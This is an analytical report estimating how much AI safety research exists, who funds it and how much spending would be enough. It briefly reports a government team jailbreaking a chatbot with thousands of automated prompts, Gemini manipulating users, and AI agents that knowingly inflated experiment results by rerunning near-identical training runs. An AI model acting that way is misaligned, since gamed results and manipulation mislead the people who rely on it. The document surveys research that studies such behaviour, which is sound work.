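Interpretability is the largest topic at the conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. It overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. Alignment training comes next, with 457. Only nine papers are about control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study it. Three deal with biological risks.

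Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The classifier gave each paper a single topic, so it could easily have put a control experiment under monitoring, which has 53 papers. The count also leaves out a lot of safety research that appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts. Still, scheming and deception account for 34 papers in eight years, which is few for a subject that worries the public so much.

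Strauss and colleagues worry about a different set of gaps. In their sample, company research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, while universities do most of the work on bias. They searched all the generative AI papers for risks that arise once people are using a product, such as medical errors, misinformation and models that manipulate or flatter their users. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these risks. The companies had eight papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. Only four papers overall covered moderation and filtering, although every major chatbot depends on them.

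Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the danger. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would say that companies give far too little attention to existential risk. Both complaints can be fair, because a paper on training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may not help with either superintelligence or a teenager's dependence on the chatbot.

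### What three developers published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the most detailed study of frontier developers' papers. It covers January 2022 to July 2024, so it is now a historical record. The researchers looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI that could help to build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm. They counted a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80 papers, read the title and abstract of each, and assigned it to the best-fitting of 11 categories.

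The table sets their results beside the closest categories in the conference count. The match is rough.

| Topic | Three developers, 2022 to July 2024 | Conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness and red-teaming | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
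| Power-seeking, dishonesty and scheming | 6 (8%) | 34 (1%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

The developers' other four papers were on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and on designing AI that is safe from the start. Developers and academics evidently favor many of the same topics. The developers devoted a larger share of their papers to testing for dangers, probably because they had new models to test and had promised governments they would test them.

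To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues asked how each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Interpretability is less visible to customers, but it impresses the engineers whom companies want to hire. Companies gain little from research on model organisms, which brings no quick profit and may encourage regulation by showing that models can deceive. A company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may also find it harder to deny negligence later. Each company has less reason to study accidents caused by interactions between several companies' systems, because nobody knows whom to blame for them.

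They concluded that research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems and safety by design would probably progress slowly without funding from governments, charities or universities. They also noted that although companies do plenty of testing, it still needs outside money because a company benefits from tests its own models can pass.

The forecast has been only partly right. Delaney and colleagues thought companies in general would avoid research on model organisms, but that Anthropic might continue it. Anthropic now pays outside fellows to work on model organisms and control, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff supervise work on both topics at MATS. OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents, which is close to what Delaney and colleagues meant by control. They had expected companies to adopt control if outsiders showed that it worked.

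The study's zeros should also be read with caution. Google DeepMind had a team working on games and interacting agents, and had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search missed some of this work because the titles didn't contain the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. An earlier version of the study had left out other papers because of a fault in its code. In a sample of 80, a few such omissions can reduce a small topic's count to zero.

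### Research that companies don't publish

Every count of papers misses work that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies keep work private. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, so publishing it could help competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers, so Delaney and colleagues think companies do more work on robustness than their papers show. Some results could matter to national security. Writing a paper also takes weeks that a team may prefer to spend on its next experiment.

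*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues confidently from several people's accounts that frontier developers keep some safety research to themselves, but its explanations for this are much more tentative. It suggests that a company might hold back a method that makes its models safer so that it can use their safety as a selling point or have an advantage when regulation tightens. A reader added that research on supervising AI where people can't easily check its work is also useful for capabilities, so companies probably wouldn't publish it by default.

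Companies seem to be publishing less research overall. Strauss and colleagues found some sign of a general decline in generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have been withholding papers from competitors, but it was also changing from a research laboratory into the maker of Gemini. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response to frontier companies publishing less.

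Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 22 papers on extreme risks in 2023, 34 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's list. Anthropic accounts for most of the growth, while Google DeepMind's total fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025. The list doesn't show whether Google DeepMind did less safety research or published less of what it did.

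### From papers back to people

Adding academics could easily double the estimated size of the technical field. If each of the 804 conference papers without a tie to a tracked organisation took one person-year of work, shared among all its authors, the total would be equivalent to about 800 people working full time, more than the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count. If each paper took half a person-year, the total would be about 400. These rough estimates leave out NeurIPS papers and the many submissions rejected by the conferences, which accept only 20% to 30%. But they include some papers from companies outside the tracked list, and some of the papers may be only loosely about safety.

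The same conversion would badly underestimate companies' safety work. Anthropic published 20 papers on extreme risks in 2025. McAleese counted 40 full-time technical safety staff there that year, and Glass.ai found 119 people with safety jobs in March 2026. That is two to six person-years per paper. The staff also tested models before release, built monitors and did research that Anthropic didn't publish or that the institute's list doesn't cover.

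Papers are an equally poor guide to money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research topics arise and who funds them, finds that scientific attention to interpretability was about 37 times what its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, by contrast, money arrived ahead of publications. Much of the gap for interpretability probably comes from salaries that companies pay without grants, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found. A donor who looked only at grants would therefore think interpretability was severely underfunded.

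## Safety work by governments and smaller firms

Paper counts miss much of what governments do about AI safety, because a government institute often shares its test results only with the developer or with security agencies. Headcounts include the main institutes, but they go out of date quickly. In 2025 McAleese put the UK's AI Security Institute at 50 full-time staff. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy.

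### Britain, the United States and the European Union

| Body | Money per year | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| US centre for testing AI models | $10 million, plus a loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit | Can demand information and access to models, and impose penalties |

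The British institute's £66 million pays for both testing models and research. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The institute tells companies about such faults so that they can fix them. Other staff study how to oversee a model that may be misaligned, and whether models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Breaking one chatbot's defences mainly helps the company that made it, but a reliable way to catch models that behave better during tests would help everyone who tests models.

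The institute's £66 million budget is a poor guide to how many people do the work. The institute pays at most £145,000 a year below senior level, so the salaries of 100 technical staff come to no more than about £14.5 million. The full budget would pay for nearly 300 people at the $300,000 per researcher that Farquhar assumed for companies.

The institute seems to spend most of its money in-house. It says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, presumably including some money from partners such as OpenAI. Even if it paid the whole £15 million itself in one year, that would be less than a quarter of its budget. The UK government launched an earlier scheme for outsiders, worth £5 million, in March 2025.

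It's less clear how much the institute's researchers can find out about the models they study. The institute says companies give it privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't learn how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods and little else. That access would be enough for testing, but it would limit alignment research, because developers use training to shape what a model tries to do.

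The institute's future looked doubtful in early 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warned that political support for it had weakened, and describes a $100,000 grant to a think tank for polling and publicity to defend the institute. The government has since increased its support. In July a minister said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported, and the autumn Budget gave it an extra £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a three-year period for some other items but no period for this money. If spread over three years, the £120 million would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year.

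The same Budget shows how easily a government's total can grow when broader security spending is counted. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, puts the £120 million in a package of more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives". The package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. A count limited to alignment would include only part of the £120 million.

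The US centre has a much smaller budget. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the last three financial years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million this year. Some comparisons include the loan and others don't, which is why some put the British budget at six times the US one and others at eight or nine times.

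Other parts of the US government also do this kind of research. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the centre's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the House members who set the agency's budget. Some of the other $45 million probably pays for work that ETO's broad definition would include but McAleese's would not.

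By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. But in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that it has no permanent director. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several recent models list faults that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. These documents may understate the centre's work, since it does some testing in classified settings, but its research does little for the field if nobody else can read it.

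The centre's budget may soon grow. Officials asked Congress to raise it from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while proposing deep cuts to NIST as a whole (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Not all of the increase would go to safety, because the plan also includes promoting American AI abroad and analysing Chinese models. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, more than Britain's institute had before its latest increase.

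The EU AI Office mainly enforces the law. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the office has been able to compel developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. It has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 more people, largely for enforcement. The new hires would outnumber the safety unit's current staff, but they might add very little research.

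Enforcement needs research when no suitable test exists yet. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two nonprofits developing tests of manipulation for the EU office. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Because donors are paying for this research, it won't appear in any government's budget, even though a regulator needs it.

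Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes. The three bodies in the table have perhaps 170 technical staff in total, assuming the American centre has about 30. Correcting McAleese's British figure adds around 50 people to his technical total, whereas using Glass.ai's figures for the big companies added almost 300.

### The $8 billion question

Smaller companies affect the funding totals more, because a single one can have more money than all the charities in the field combined. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that 29 new laboratories had raised $23 billion in total. Researchers who left the big companies founded many of these laboratories. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories had released a commercial product.

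The best known of the smaller firms working on safety is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The company says its "one goal and one product" is a safe superintelligence, and it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead.

The table compares safety and capabilities funding depending on whether that $8 billion counts as safety money. It starts from $5 billion for safety, the upper limit that 80,000 Hours gives for philanthropic funding, and $15 billion for capabilities, the amount the other new laboratories raised. It leaves out the frontier developers, whose spending would far exceed everything else.

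| How to count Safe Superintelligence | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities money per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as safety | $13 billion | $15 billion | $1.20 |
| All as capabilities | $5 billion | $23 billion | $4.60 |
| Half as each | $9 billion | $19 billion | $2.10 |
| In full as both | $13 billion | $23 billion | $1.80 |

The last row counts $8 billion twice, so its columns add up to more than the total raised. This double counting is acceptable for estimating how much money has some connection with safety, but not for calculating safety's share of the total.

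Counting the company as a safety organization makes the field's funding appear more than two and a half times as large. If returns are logarithmic, an additional dollar then appears about 60% less valuable.

The company's stated purpose supports counting its money as both safety and capabilities spending. But $8 billion would pay for almost 27,000 years of a researcher's time at Farquhar's rate, so the company will presumably spend much of it on chips for building superintelligence. If a stated commitment to safety were enough, the $107 billion that Anthropic recently raised would count too, and the word "neglected" would lose its meaning. It seems better to count both companies' money as capabilities spending, apart from the staff and compute they assign mainly to safety, though neither publishes those figures.

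Some smaller laboratories are easier to classify because their work counts as safety research by almost any definition. Conjecture, an alignment startup, has explored a design called Cognitive Emulation, which limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways that people can follow, so that it is easier to control.

### Companies that sell safety

Other firms help customers to understand, test or protect frontier models but don't build them. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability. Testing firms attack a customer's chatbot to find its weaknesses before criminals do, and security firms watch for stolen data or for agents that exceed their permissions.

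Sales figures would exaggerate how much research safety companies do, and so would staff totals. For example, a security firm with 40 employees might have 10 who sell the product, 20 who maintain it and 10 who look for new kinds of attack. Counting all its employees would add 40 people to the field, though only 10 of them do research. The other 30 may do more to prevent harm this year than many researchers, but they don't help to answer the questions that alignment researchers are stuck on.

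Governments are also becoming customers. Britain's autumn package includes a £25 million fund for firms working on AI and cyber security, and at least £60 million more for a scheme that buys new technology from British companies. The second sum also covers health care, so only part of it will pay for AI safety.

### China

McAleese's technical list included a single Chinese group. In July 2026, Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, identified 28 important Chinese groups, 20 of them at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Many papers appear around conference deadlines, so two separate months are weak evidence of a trend. If each group had the equivalent of five full-time researchers, which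 is a guess, China would add about 140 people to the technical total, more than the correction for Britain.

Hardly any of these people seem to work independently. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". He said he had met plenty of talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but the only openings were an underfunded doctoral route and a few other posts.

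Corvino blames how Chinese charity works more than a lack of concern about AI. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. But charities there must follow the Communist Party's leadership, and donors mostly choose causes that officials already approve of, such as education and health. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

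Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese nonprofits that had raised 80–90% of their money abroad came to raise that share at home in the years after the law passed. The new AI fortunes in California may therefore widen the difference between the American and Chinese safety fields.

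"Basically no money" is only one well-informed person's description. EconoTimes points out that neither the donation figures nor Concordia's paper count measures how much money independent groups receive.

In China, the state does much of the safety work that nonprofits do elsewhere, usually through institutions with other priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does safety work but also trains models to be more capable. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also develops the InternLM models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the lab has published a strategy for reducing frontier risks and the results of its own risk evaluations.

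CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British institute, launched in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing academy and other institutions. A headcount that added its members to the staff of those institutions would count the same people twice.

Corvino thinks state support can't fully replace independent groups. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now fairly mainstream sounded like science fiction, and researchers could pursue them without persuading an official first. A young American can still join a small nonprofit and spend years on a question that neither the government nor any big company considers important, which is much harder to do in China.

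Chinese firms have found ways to make money from AI safety. Before a company can launch an AI product to the public, it has to get onto a government list, which has more than 6,000 approved companies. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that offer to handle the filing, and more ambitious firms that sell their own safety services. If each filing took a specialist two weeks, 6,000 filings would take about 250 years of full-time work, but very little of that work would be research.

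### Whether laws will pay for research

Illinois will soon create a market for audits. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If ten developers each paid $3 million, the total of $30 million would be twice what the US government's testing centre has this year, and enough for about 100 auditors at $300,000 each. This money would come in every year, even if donations dried up or AI shares crashed.

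How much this improves safety depends on what the auditors have to do and whether developers have to follow their recommendations. Transformer describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Developers would then have good reason to choose the cheapest and least inquisitive firm. The bill would let the US centre license and oversee auditors, which might prevent the worst abuses if the centre had enough staff to do it properly.

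Most compliance work isn't research, because checking that a company followed its own safety policy, or running a standard test on a new model, produces information only about that company or model. An auditor does research when the work produces a method or finding that others can use, as FAR.AI did with manipulation. Early audits may involve a fair amount of research, because nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm that a model behaves the same whether or not it detects that it is being watched. Once regulators settle on a standard procedure, auditors will have less reason to develop new methods.

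Audit firms will also compete with research groups for staff. The people who can test a frontier model well are often the experienced researchers whom nonprofits already struggle to hire. The Illinois law could therefore raise spending on safety in its first years while taking researchers away from harder problems. It might help more later, if audit firms hire and train some of the newcomers whom research groups have no room for.

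## Whether safety research is keeping pace, and how much would be enough

Safety research has grown by every count so far, but so has capabilities research. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese fitted a curve to his yearly figures and found that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. A commenter compared his chart with one of capabilities researchers and thought the number of capabilities researchers was rising by 30 to 40% a year.

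If both rates held for n years, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would be

starting ratio × (1.21 ÷ 1.35)ⁿ

taking 35% as the middle of the commenter's range. After five years the ratio would be 58% of what it was. A field that began with 600 safety researchers and 6,000 capabilities researchers would have about 1,560 and 26,900, so 1 to 10 would have become 1 to 17. With capabilities growing at 30% the ratio would fall to 70% of its starting value, and at 40% to 48%. The safety field would have more than doubled and still lost ground.

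The 21% is probably too low. McAleese used each organisation's 2025 staff for every earlier year, so his total includes growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones. It therefore leaves out the growth of Google DeepMind's safety staff, which was more than 25% a year since Farquhar's count in 2016. He may also have overstated growth by missing organisations that closed years ago, which are harder to find, but this error is probably smaller. If safety staff grew by about 30% a year, they roughly kept up with the low end of the commenter's range, though that range is one reader's impression of a chart.

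Conference papers seem to show the opposite trend, with safety's share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Both trends can be real, mainly because most of the new papers came from academics whom McAleese didn't count. Secrecy about capabilities research may also raise safety's share of papers. For example, a company might have 100 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, who each publish one paper a year. Suppose it then doubles its capabilities staff but lets them publish only 50 papers a year, while its safety staff grows to 15 and still publishes one paper each. Safety's share of its researchers would fall from 9% to 7%, while safety's share of its papers would rise from 9% to 23%.

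### Where the spending ratios come from

Spending ratios are far larger. People who call safety neglected often say that the world spends 100 times as much on capabilities as on safety, or even 10,000 times. The same capabilities figure can produce both ratios if the safety figures differ. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expected this year's AI investment to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. Suppose that investment is $500 billion.

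| What counts as safety spending | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' 2019 ceiling for AI safety and pandemic prevention together | $50 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours' current high estimate for alignment and control | $1 billion | 500 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours' ceiling for all philanthropic funding of AI safety | $5 billion | 100 to 1 |

The first row compares a 2019 budget with a 2026 one, but the bigger problem is that much of the $500 billion doesn't pay for capabilities research. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* makes the same point about chips. Even frontier developers use many of their chips to answer customers' questions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

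Comparing the cost of chips and data centres with safety researchers' salaries makes the gap look even wider, partly because a salary covers one year while a data centre lasts for several. The comparison also counts the chips that safety researchers use as capabilities spending. For example, a hypothetical company might buy $10 billion of chips and employ 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers at $500,000 each. Its chips cost 200 times as much as its safety salaries. But if the chips last five years, they cost $2 billion a year, and if half of them serve customers, the research share is $1 billion. If safety researchers use 6% of that share, the company spends $110 million a year on safety salaries and chips and $1.44 billion on capabilities, about 13 times as much.

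| Yearly cost | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $60 million | $940 million |
| Salaries | $50 million | $500 million |
| Total | $110 million | $1,440 million |

The ratio is now 13 to 1. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on rough labels, and other companies may devote a smaller share. Still, the ratio at a leading developer is probably closer to 10 or 20 to 1 than to 10,000 to 1. That is a large imbalance, close to the 10 to 1 ratio for researchers in 80,000 Hours' figures.

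### When AI does part of the research

Using headcounts to track research effort assumes that a researcher does about as much this year as last year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives reason to doubt that. By mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

An agent's day isn't worth a person's day, so let v be its value as a fraction of one. Each researcher then does the work of

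1 + 3.1v

people. If v is 0.1, that is 1.3 people, and if v is 0.5 it is about 2.6. The ratio of safety to capabilities effort stays the same as long as both groups get the same help. If agents are worth 0.5 to capabilities researchers and only 0.1 to safety researchers, 1 to 10 becomes about 1 to 19, with no change in anyone's headcount.

Researchers outside the companies are likely to get less help from AI agents, because agents are expensive. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A nonprofit that spends $300,000 a year on each researcher would have to spend 50% more to match that. The $1,000 in credits that Anthropic usually gives outside researchers would last less than two days at that rate.

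How much v is worth depends on the task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on complete research projects. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method. The target was a method that human researchers had recently published in a paper neither model had seen. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after allowing for the fact that it slowed training down. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

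Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their own notes show that they knew this was misleading. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short of it. This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome in two case studies, where agents managed the engineering but not the research.

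For now, headcounts still matter because they measure how many people can choose a good question and tell whether an answer is right. OpenAI's data fit this, since planning is a tiny part of what its agents produce, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Misleading write-ups may also be a bigger problem for safety researchers than for their colleagues, because Epoch AI could check its agents against a known score, but nobody has such a score for whether a model would betray its overseers.

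This could change quickly. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system could also work on safety, but OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

### A third of research budgets

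*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is the best-known target for safety's share of research spending. An advantage of a fixed share is that safety funding grows automatically when capabilities funding does.

The target has had little effect. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of it, and OpenAI fell short of its earlier pledge of 20%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and admit independent auditors. As Gan notes, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed a legal minimum in August.

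Raising safety's share of research compute to a third would slow progress less than one might expect. If Anthropic's share went from 6% to a third overnight, safety research would get more than five times as much compute and the rest of its research would lose 29%. Anthropic's spending on compute was recently doubling about every six months. At that rate, capabilities research would return to its old level in about three months. Finding enough experienced people to use the extra compute well would take longer.

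A company could also reach a third by relabelling existing work. "Ethical use" can cover a lot of work on bias and content moderation, and if training on human feedback counts as well, some companies may be much closer to the target than Anthropic's figure suggests. A third is also a round number, and judging whether it is too much or too little requires estimating how large the danger is and how much research would reduce it.

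### Jones's model of spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to estimate how much spending would be enough in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

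In his model, a typical person spends a share s of each year's income on reducing the risk from AI for T years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or does not. The probability that it does is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where

- δ₀ = the risk if nobody spends anything (1%)
- φ = the share of the risk that money can remove (one half)
- ξ = the fraction of that removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove (one half)
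- T = the number of years before the danger arrives (10)

Jones assumes no weight for the welfare of future generations. With these inputs, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the inputs | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
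| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the simulations gave zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it.

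These amounts look much too high given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values life after those ten years at roughly 120 times a year's income, so the reduction is worth 120 × 0.33%, or 0.4 years of income. People would be paying four times what the extra safety is worth to them. The likely cause is that, in his equation, he compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one.

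If all ten years of cost count, the value of the first dollar is

−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 120 = 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 ≈ $0.42

and the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is nothing. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected model gives about 8% of GDP a year. So large budgets can still make sense, but they need a higher risk than Jones assumed, or some concern for future generations.

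The assumed returns matter just as much, and nobody has measured ξ. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so in this model the first $1 billion removes about 0.002% of the removable risk. Anyone who funds safety research presumably thinks it is far more effective than that. If $10 billion a year for ten years instead removed a tenth of the removable risk, the reduction would be worth about $1.7 trillion, or 17 times its cost, using Jones's 1% risk and his value of life. Someone who accepts all his other inputs could therefore support ten times today's research budget but reject spending 8% of GDP.

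Some advocates of more funding have quoted the larger numbers without these conditions. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts Jones's results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The lower figure is more than 3 orders of magnitude (1,000 times) above current spending only if the whole field spends less than $290 million a year, and Coefficient Giving alone gave more than that in 2025. The spending in Jones's results also needn't be on research. The 4% of GDP in his Covid-19 comparison was mostly economic activity that people gave up, and the nearest equivalent for AI might be slower development.

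A second economic model leaves out returns. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential catastrophe. They contrast this with an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But their 10% is what society should give up for certainty that AI will turn out well, which no research programme can provide. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because one is a share of consumption and the other is a share of publications.

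### Gan's model of compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a single company should divide its compute. His model covers the 18 months between an AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms the top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Gan assumes that if the company keeps this split, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. He takes this number from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range that begins at 25%.

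Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. At the 5% share, the knowledge gained in eight months halves the danger from then on. More compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of compute, the speed relative to the starting plan is

½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)

so tripling the share to about 15% makes learning only 36% faster.

A regulator then decides how much service customers can lose. In Gan's main case, the limit is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capabilities research keeps its 50% share, so new capabilities are not delayed.

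| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Timing accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. The importance of timing also makes "keeping pace" a doubtful goal. In the best plan, safety's share starts near the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted and then shrinks. A falling share would therefore not be alarming if safety research had started large, but AI safety started tiny.

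When Gan assumes a lower starting risk of 25%, the best plan cuts it to 14%, and when he assumes 5%, the plan cuts it to 2.6%. The assumed risk changes the result a great deal but hardly affects which plan is best. The assumption about the returns to safety research is a bigger weakness. Gan set the returns so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another judgement from the AI Futures Project's example. He also tried other assumptions, with safety's share fixed at 14.5%.

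| Assumption about safety research | Risk with safety at 5% | Risk with safety at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as productive again | 51% | 31% |
| Knowledge carries over only partly to stronger models | 87% | 77% |
| Knowledge carries over fully, but the danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Nearly tripling safety compute cuts risk by 20 percentage points in the first case and by less than one point in the last. So the exact share of compute matters less here than whether today's methods will work on stronger models.

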